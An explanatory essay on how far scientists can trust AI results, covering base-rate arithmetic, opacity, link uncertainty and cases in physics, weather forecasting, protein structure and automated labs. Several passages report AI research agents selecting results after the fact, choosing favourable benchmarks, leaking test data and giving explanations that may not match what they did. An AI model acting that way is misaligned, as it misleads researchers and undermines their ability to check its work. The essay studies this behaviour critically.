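| True hypotheses | 50 | 100 |
| True hypotheses that test positive | 40 | 80 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 47.5 | 495 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 46% | 14% |

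The researchers find twice as many truths as before, but a positive result is now much less trustworthy because a smaller share of the hypotheses are true. The larger number of hypotheses doesn't cause the drop, since if 5% of the 10,000 were true, 46% of the positive results would still be true. The 1% is only an assumption, and a system with better judgement could propose a larger share of true hypotheses. If 20% of its hypotheses were true, 80% of the positive results would be too.

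Replication removes most of the false results. If the researchers repeat the test on the 575 hypotheses that passed, they can expect 64 true ones and about 25 false ones to pass again, so about 72% of the remaining results are true. A third test raises this to about 98%, but by then almost half of the 100 true hypotheses have been wrongly rejected. Several hundred extra tests may be affordable if each is a quick laboratory measurement, but not if each is a clinical trial.

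The calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a faulty instrument caused a false positive, repeating the test with that instrument will probably produce it again. Two laboratories that analyse their data with the same AI model may also make the same mistake.

By contrast, suppose a proof checker accepts one false proof in a billion, and only 1% of 10,000 attempted proofs are correct. The expected number of false proofs it accepts would be about 0.00001, so practically every accepted proof would be correct. Even if only one attempt in a million were correct, an accepted proof would still have about a 99.9% chance of being correct. An AI system can therefore fail thousands of times before it finds a proof without making that proof less trustworthy, unless one of the attempts exploits a bug in the checker.

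Whether to trust an experimental result depends partly on how many other attempts failed. If someone tests 20 false hypotheses at a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one positive result is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the paper reports only the positive result, readers can't tell how many hypotheses were tested.

Mo describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two open-source AI systems that carry out research and write papers. The systems' faults included selecting results after the fact, choosing favourable benchmarks and letting test data leak into the training data. The evaluators found that readers of the finished papers could easily miss these problems, and that detecting them required the code and the logs of the whole process.

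Two systems are a small sample, and people select results too. But an agent that can run thousands of analyses overnight has far more to select from. It is also easier to supervise in one respect, because software can record every analysis automatically. Mo recommends keeping these records by default, so that nobody has to reconstruct the work later. Readers could then count the hypotheses the agent tried before it found the one in the paper.

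### Epistemic opacity

People also hesitate to trust AI because they can't follow how it reaches its answers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described this problem for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all the parts of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all those parts. For example, a colleague's calculation is opaque to you until you read it, but a large weather simulation is essentially opaque to every human because nobody could follow so many steps.

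Humphreys thought this put people in a new predicament, because they now have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, make the predicament worse. Scientists choose the equations in a weather simulation, but a network's rule comes from training, which adjusts up to billions of numbers. People with access to the network can see these numbers but can't tell what they mean just by looking.

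The computer check of the Riemann proof is also essentially opaque by Humphreys's definition, but people can repeat it with a different program. Opacity removes one way of justifying a result, but people can still trust the result if they can justify it another way.

### Discovery and justification

The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists can accept the structure without trusting dreams, because they have other evidence for it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people evaluate the evidence for it.

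Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is harmless when AI is used only for discovery. In one of his examples, from knot theory, researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. This led mathematicians to a conjecture, which they corrected after finding exceptions and then proved. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

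His other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the largest change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede thinks the improved theory is justified because it fits the physics and predicts better than the old one, whatever went on inside the network. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score with a formula that has two adjustable numbers. This supports Duede's point that people can use what a network has found without keeping the network.

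Duede acknowledges a limit to his defence. If scientists treat the network's output as a finding, they have to justify it, and opacity prevents them from examining the reasons behind it. He thinks accuracy on test data usually falls short of what most disciplines demand. That standard may be too strict for weather forecasts, where a long record of success is excellent evidence, but his warning is fair for a model with a short record or one used under new conditions.

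*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists also have to judge when a model's outputs are reliable enough to guide further research. The calculation above supports this. After the same positive test result, hypotheses from one set were 46% likely to be true and hypotheses from the other 14%, and the only relevant difference was the quality of their source. The source therefore matters in a science that relies on error-prone tests, whereas it makes almost no difference in mathematics once a proof has passed the check.

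Duede could reply that scientists should test more, since the source hardly matters after enough independent tests. This is right when they can run those tests. But AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has produced about 200 million structures, and laboratories can't measure them all. A biologist who relies on an untested structure is using the prediction as a finding, and has to justify that by how well AlphaFold has done on similar proteins.

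### Evidence that links a model to the world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks people blame a model's opacity when the problem is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world. Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate areas. This showed that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not that they do so in real cities. Researchers needed evidence about why people move to show that, and some limited evidence came years later.

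Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it leaves the link between the model and the world uncertain. She compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a good deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is fairly strong. Even so, the developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin.
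- A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. The link is weaker, because the model partly picks up doctors' decisions to order a test and not the causes of the disease.
- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the photographs also show how people groom themselves and choose pictures, so the link to hormones is very weak.

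If the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help us understand, opacity can't explain the difference. The comparison is a good reason to think that gathering evidence about the world is often more useful than looking inside a network, since even reading every number in the third network would give no evidence about hormones.

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the opposing argument that a model can help us understand something only if we understand the model. Researchers also need some idea of what the network is responding to before they can test the link. Sullivan thinks a general idea is enough, and that methods such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result can provide it. But a highlighted mole doesn't show whether the network responded to its colour, its edge or a doctor's pen mark beside it. So opacity can make link uncertainty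 harder to reduce, even if the two are different problems.

Sullivan has since qualified her view in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that people should demand both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm. This seems sensible, since a network that recommends songs needs much less of either than one that decides who gets a biopsy.

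Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, compares these networks with phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without deriving it from a deeper theory. One example is a tide table based only on past tides, which sailors can rely on without learning anything about the Moon's gravity. If the comparison is right, a network can be trustworthy and still explain very little.

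### Prediction and understanding in science

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They say scientists would use it but wouldn't be satisfied without knowing how it made its predictions. Krenn and colleagues explain what would be missing using a theory by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks.

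On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For instance, we can think of a gas as many small particles in motion. If we heat a sealed tin of gas, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so we know the pressure rises without calculating it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that intelligibility depends on the context and can change over time, so a theory that baffles one generation may seem natural to the next.

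In his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt also requires the explanation to fit the evidence and to be consistent. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could meet all these conditions. This objection matters more now that language models can write a plausible story about almost any result. A good safeguard is to test what the explanation predicts about a case nobody has examined yet.

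Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI. As a "computational microscope", it shows people things that experiments can't yet reach. In their example, a simulation of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it. As a "resource of inspiration", it suggests ideas that people then develop. For example, a computer search for quantum experiments found one with more entanglement than expected, and physicists worked out why and used the principle elsewhere. As an "agent of understanding", it would grasp new ideas itself and could teach them to people, but in 2022 they found no example of this.

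These roles call for different kinds of trust. An inspiring suggestion can come from anywhere, because people will work out and test the idea themselves. A computational microscope needs more trust, since it is most useful where nobody can check its results by experiment. Scientists have to rely on the physics in the simulation and on its success in cases they can measure. An agent of understanding could explain its ideas, and people could then test those explanations, but being able to teach an idea wouldn't guarantee that the idea was true. Krenn and colleagues explicitly leave the truth of the explanation out of their test for understanding.

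A different danger is that people may trust AI because they think they understand more than they do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three such illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may believe they understand it, although the model may work nothing like the process that produced the data.
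- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists may think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists may believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

The last of these illusions is a particular danger when researchers use language models in place of human participants. If a psychologist asks a model to answer a questionnaire as a thousand different people would, the psychologist is testing a theory about the model. The answers are evidence about people only if someone has compared the model's answers with those of real people on similar questions.

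The evidence for these warnings is mostly indirect. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves. This does not show that physicists misjudge their own models. Messeri and Crockett also admit that any popular new tool can narrow the range of methods in a field, but they argue that AI could do so in many fields at once, which would weaken replication. If most laboratories rely on a few similar models, agreement between two laboratories is weaker evidence than it used to be.

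### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Suppose a company asks biologists to trust its model's conclusions about a disease because the model has solved famous problems in mathematics. That record is some evidence of ability. A system that can keep track of a very long argument will probably be good at deriving predictions from a theory and finding mistakes in a statistical analysis. The record is quite strong evidence of ability in much of theoretical physics, which is close to mathematics.

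It is much weaker evidence that the model's untested conclusions are true. The proofs that became famous had passed a check by experts or by Lean. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the unsuccessful attempts behind its October release ended in a convincing but false proof and how many ended with the model admitting failure. This matters to biologists because they have no equivalent of Lean to catch the convincing failures. Someone who judged chatbots only by the published proof of Erdős problem 1196 would also greatly overestimate their reliability, because most later attempts to get a proof from them failed.

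Training is another reason for caution. Developers can reward correct mathematics automatically, but they would have to wait for a trial to reward a correct claim about a disease. They can instead have people or other models judge the answers, but this partly rewards answers for looking right. A model trained this way could improve more at persuading biologists than at biology. Automated laboratories may provide experimental results faster, but growing cells still takes time.

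*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on simulated tasks from eight areas of science. The agents were often good at tasks with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, but did worse when they had to form and test hypotheses, for example to work out which ions were in a solution. On the hardest version of the ion task, even the best agent scored below 60%.

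Ríos-García and colleagues also studied the written records of the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in only 26%, an agent revised a belief after finding evidence against it. They conclude that this reasoning process can't justify the results it produces. That is a good reason to test the agents' conclusions before accepting them, though an independent experiment could still confirm them.

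The percentages may not apply to current models, which are far more capable than the 2024 and 2025 models tested. The steps in the records were also labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself one of the models in the experiment. Agents ignored evidence more often on tasks with a known procedure (82%) than on tasks that required hypotheses (60%), but they generally did better on the tasks with a known procedure. Ignoring a result may do little harm when the next step is the same either way. The task scores are therefore clearer evidence than the labels that being good at one kind of work doesn't make an agent equally good at another.

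### Can an AI system vouch for itself?

A scientist who doubts a colleague's result can ask how they got it. A language model will usually give a fluent answer to the same question, but Mo warns that the answer may not reflect what the model did. People also misremember and invent reasons, though Mo and Buzzard both point out that a model has no reputation to lose.

Reputation is only part of the reason to believe a colleague, since an honest scientist can be wrong about their own reasoning. Laboratory notebooks and raw data are often better evidence than anyone's memory. The same applies to AI, which is a reason to prefer Mo's proposal to keep automatic records over asking the model to explain itself afterwards.

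A model's explanation can still be valuable if people treat it as a new claim to test. Mathematicians can check an explanation of why a theorem holds, whether or not the model found the proof that way. If the explanation is that a drug works by blocking a certain enzyme, biologists can remove the enzyme from cells and see whether the drug still has an effect.

When an explanation is only about what the model did, people need a record of its actions to check it. Suppose a model leaves three patients out of an analysis and says their blood-pressure readings were faulty. That may be true, but the explanation would sound the same if the model had removed them to get a better result. A log could show whether it excluded them before or after it saw how the drug had affected them, and the clinic could check whether the instruments were faulty.

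## How has relying on AI worked out in other sciences?

Physicists, weather forecasters and biologists now rely on AI, but for different reasons, and they have learned different amounts from it. Physicists can check an AI system's calculation by redoing it, and forecasters can wait a few days to see where a storm went. Biologists may need months in a laboratory to test a single prediction.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

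*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, without hints, on 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A leading expert in the right speciality would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. The answers are very hard to guess, and each is a number or a short list of numbers, so a computer can grade it.

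In one problem, the agent has to find a quantity called the Page time for a model of a black hole in four dimensions. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five. A physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the endpoints, where ordinary numerical methods break down. One of the paper's own authors needed about a day to do this. The agents' scores out of 50 were:

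| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. Each agent attempted the problems only once under each condition, so small differences mean little. If we treat the 50 problems as a random sample, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate between about 89% and nearly 100%.

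The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would notice at once. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions. Astra's mistakes were rarer, but without web search it wrongly declared two of the problems impossible.

### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to all of those problems turned out to be right.

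Other physics tests have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports physicists' reviews of six of them. For three tests based on existing exercises and exams, the physicists checked 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They found the model at fault in only four. In another case, the model had given the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, while the answer key had $\sqrt6\,P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. On a harder test of condensed matter theory, the physicists had to repair 29 of the 50 questions, and the model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

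The corrected scores may be slightly too high. For most of the tests, the physicists reviewed only questions the model seemed to have failed, so they would have missed any mistake the model shared with the answer key. They also dropped questions they considered faulty, so the scores before and after correction don't cover exactly the same questions.

An expert's answer can therefore no longer be the final standard for this kind of calculation, but Astra's answer shouldn't replace it. The experts in Chandra's study changed their solutions because they understood the calculations well enough to find their own mistakes. A better standard is for two people or systems to work out the answer independently, and for someone to trace any disagreement to a particular step. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so their solutions may not have been independent.

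*PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. Two mistakes can cancel out and leave a correct number. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers, so Astra's 98% measures how often its answers were right, not how often a physicist could have learned something from its reasoning.

Calculation is also only one part of physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct a theory and find a good question to ask about it. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. The team hasn't measured this and accepts that others may have had different experiences.

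Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects for research students. If students stop doing such calculations, fewer people will be able to find the mistake the next time an expert and a machine disagree.

### Hurricane forecasts

Conventional weather models solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, usually on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a neural network trained on decades of weather records, and nobody can read a theory of hurricanes from the numbers it learned. TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* explains that the model infers patterns statistically instead of starting from physical laws, and that it can produce a forecast in minutes.

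But forecasters can test the model on every storm. They record its predictions in advance, then measure how far the storm was from the predicted position (track error) and how far its winds were from the predicted strength (intensity error). By the end of October 2025, in its first season, it was the best available model for both track and intensity, averaged over that season's 13 Atlantic storms.

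Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that its track forecasts have been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, puts the advantage at up to 30% for five-day forecasts, counting storms up to 6 September. The model's intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a longer comparison, published in *Nature* in August, in which the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company compares this to about a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology.

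The hurricane centre publishes a comparison of forecasts with what each storm did, so outsiders can check the company's account of its own product, which would normally deserve some suspicion. The company also can't choose which storms to include or adjust a forecast after the storm has passed.

Forecasters still use their own judgment. According to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*, they use models as guidance and correct for the biases they know about. The official forecast draws on several models, including DeepMind's. This can make it less accurate on average than the best model, but it gives some protection when that model performs poorly.

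Another AI model had a good record on one task but not on a closely related one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both a leading physics-based model and an AI version. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the AI version predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 better than the physics-based one but had basically no skill at predicting intensity. A forecast has no skill if it does no better than a simple rule based on past storms. The AI version likely did poorly on intensity because the weather records used to train such models blur the small core of a hurricane, where the winds are strongest. Trusting its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were so good would have been a serious mistake.

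Forecasters found this weakness without looking inside the network, by scoring track and intensity separately. DeepMind's model has a better record, but that record is weaker evidence for trusting its forecast of a very unusual storm. A physics-based model is valuable in that case even if it is less accurate on average, because the laws of motion also apply to storms unlike any seen before.

### Protein structures

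A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes from the amino acid sequence about as accurately as an experiment could measure them. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A low score often means this part of the protein has no fixed shape. Biologists can use these scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on, without knowing how the network arrived at it.

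AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *From Hallucination to Reliability* describes a new risk with this version, which builds a structure much as an image generator makes a picture and may invent a plausible shape for a region that doesn't have one. Its developers reduced this problem by adding predictions from an older model to the training data. Those predictions show shapeless regions as long, loose loops, so AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them that way too. It also ranks several candidate structures, which helps flag bad ones.

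*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and similar models still produce physically impossible structures, such as ones with atoms too close together. These errors can distort the pocket where a drug is supposed to bind, even if the rest of the prediction looks accurate. Software can catch many of them, because chemists know how close two atoms can get.

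A wrong prediction is harder to catch when it looks physically possible. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a test with ATP, a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy. Proteins hold ATP partly through positive charges, which attract it. Researchers reversed those charges in the sequence, which should have stopped ATP from binding. The AI models still put ATP in the same place, and their confidence hardly fell.

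The models had probably learned that proteins of this kind bind ATP, not that opposite charges attract. Both rules give the same prediction for natural proteins, but they give different predictions when someone alters the protein, as people do when designing new ones. The confidence score was not useful for detecting the error, and the researchers recognised it only because they knew how the charges should affect binding.

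AlphaFold also has difficulty with proteins that can switch between two shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) discusses a test on 92 such proteins whose alternative shapes were in AlphaFold's training data. Even after generating about 300,000 structures, AlphaFold found the alternative shape for only 35% of them. For proteins outside the training data, it succeeded for one of seven.

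This looks like memorisation, but seven proteins is a very small sample. If the true success rate were 35% for both groups, AlphaFold would still do this badly on seven new proteins about 23% of the time. Some of its wrong answers are better evidence of memorisation. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, and AlphaFold 2 could detect this pattern in the related sequences it receives as input. It sometimes predicted shapes that contradicted strong signals of this kind, so it was probably reproducing a memorised structure instead of using those signals.

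The models keep improving, but *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) lists precise atomic detail and changes of shape among the remaining challenges.

### Did AlphaFold explain folding?

Biologists have long wanted to know which shape a given protein chain will fold into and how the forces between its atoms bring it there. AlphaFold predicts the final shape very well for many proteins, but it hardly addresses the second question because it doesn't follow the chain as it folds.

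Related models have learned more than a list of shapes, however. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reviews protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Without being taught chemistry, these models learn to group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water. Researchers have also found patterns inside the networks that correspond to known parts of proteins, such as the sites where chemical reactions happen. Even so, the review concludes that the models have no representation of the physical forces that drive folding.

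That conclusion may be too strong, because it is hard to prove that a network with billions of parameters lacks something. But it fits the ATP test, where a model that represented electric forces properly should have changed its prediction.

Predicted structures have still helped people understand particular proteins. If a drug stops working and the predicted structure shows that a mutation lies next to the pocket where the drug binds, a biologist has a possible explanation to test. That explanation depends on the predicted shape being right, but doesn't require a theory of how the protein folded.

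### Hypotheses that need an experiment

The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the agent returned five possible explanations within two days. Its top-ranked explanation matched the team's finding that genetic material in the bacteria acquires tails from viruses and uses them to get into new host species. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

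This was a good test in one respect, because the experiments were finished and Co-Scientist couldn't have had access to the result. But part of the idea was already in a paper the team published in 2023, which described how genetic elements of this kind take tails from viruses to spread. Co-Scientist still had to infer that this could explain how the elements reach new species, but it started with more of the answer than the team had ten years earlier.

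DeepMind suggests that the answer would have saved the team years. It might have, but the team would still have needed the experiments to know that the first explanation was better than the other four. We can also learn little from one success about how often Co-Scientist is right, since a company is more likely to publicise a striking success than the failures.

In other cases, the AI's suggestion came before the experiment. *AI for Biologists* mentions Geneformer, a model that learned from measurements of gene activity in cells. Researchers used it to simulate the loss of individual genes and picked out possible treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Experiments then supported these targets. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a finished study, but much more work is needed to turn a target that works in a laboratory into a treatment for patients.

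An experiment can also mislead people if a machine interprets the results. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes and analysed the X-ray measurements of the products. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the measurements themselves the following year and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had mostly mistaken known compounds, in which certain atoms are mixed at random, for new compounds with the same atoms in a regular order. The A-Lab team defended the project but accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully.

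The laboratory's samples were real, so repeating the syntheses would probably have given the same measurements and wrong conclusion. The critics found the problem because they knew how disorder affects an X-ray pattern.

### What scientists report about their own work

To learn how AI is affecting science beyond individual cases, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and several universities surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half said they use AI every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

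The best-known result is that AI saves an average of nearly seven hours a week for scientists who report saving time with it (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). About three quarters of respondents reported saving time, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). If the others saved nothing, the average for everyone would be about five hours.

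Among scientists who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to survey figures from Mihai Codreanu quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

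These answers are weak evidence that AI speeds up generating hypotheses more than testing them, as it has sped up producing proofs more than understanding them in mathematics. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People also had to remember how large their backlog was three years earlier, and the backlog could have grown because of a funding cut or a broken instrument.

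A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily bad if the hypotheses are good. Codreanu says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, but he suspects that many are worth considering.

A scientist's estimate of time saved doesn't show whether science is producing more true results. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar laboratories with and without AI over several years and count the findings that others could confirm. A 2024 paper seemed to offer something close to this for materials research. But in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

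Records of AI use avoid some of the problems with memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a correction or clarification, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling the chatbot, for instance by testing a program or looking up a reference. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and the logs don't record whether the final results were correct.

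The survey also found that AI may be changing which questions scientists ask. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists surveyed said it encourages safer projects in their own work, and Sina reports that fewer than 30% felt more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar problems. If AI is most useful for questions with plentiful data and easily checked answers, scientists will be drawn to those questions. Hurricane tracks, for example, would get more attention than diseases that take decades to develop, even if the diseases mattered more.

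### Where people could rely on AI without understanding it

The table compares the cases by how people check the results and what happened when they relied on them.

| Case | Main check | Where reliance worked | Where people needed to understand the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | A separate calculation | Well-defined problems with a numerical answer | To find the errors in the experts' own solutions |
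| Hurricane tracks | The storm itself, within days | Ordinary storms, after two seasons of scores | To judge a forecast for a very unusual storm |
| Natural proteins | Measured structures and confidence scores | Many proteins with one stable shape | To recognise proteins that switch shape |
| Altered proteins | A new experiment | Some designs that experiments have confirmed | To notice that ATP should no longer bind |
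| Resistance in bacteria | Years of experiments | As a source of hypotheses | To design the experiments that chose between them |
| New materials | X-ray measurements read by software | Making the samples | To see that the materials weren't new |

Forecasting hurricane tracks is the clearest case where relying on AI without understanding is justified. Forecasts are tested often, nobody can influence the outcome, and the next storm usually resembles earlier ones. Predicting the structures of natural proteins with one stable shape is nearly as clear a case, because biologists have measured many structures to compare predictions with.

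The model people had come to trust gave a wrong answer for altered proteins with nearly the same confidence. People who didn't know about electric charge would have had no warning until an experiment failed. The A-Lab case was worse in one way, because its experiment seemed to have succeeded. In both cases the output looked normal, and only someone who knew the physics or chemistry had a reason to doubt it.

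Understanding a subject doesn't guarantee correct answers either. The physicists who wrote the faulty solutions understood their problems very well, but they rechecked their work only after Astra's answers differed from theirs. An AI system can therefore help people catch their errors even when nobody follows its reasoning, as long as they treat its answer as a reason to check their own.

The test with ATP suggests an easy precaution. Before relying on a model under new conditions, researchers can change the input in a way whose effect they already know and check whether the prediction changes as it should. For example, a protein designer can reverse a charge, and a meteorologist can make the sea colder and check that the predicted hurricane weakens. A model that passes may still be wrong about the case they care about, but if it fails, they learn of a weakness before they use it to plan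 an experiment or forecast a storm.
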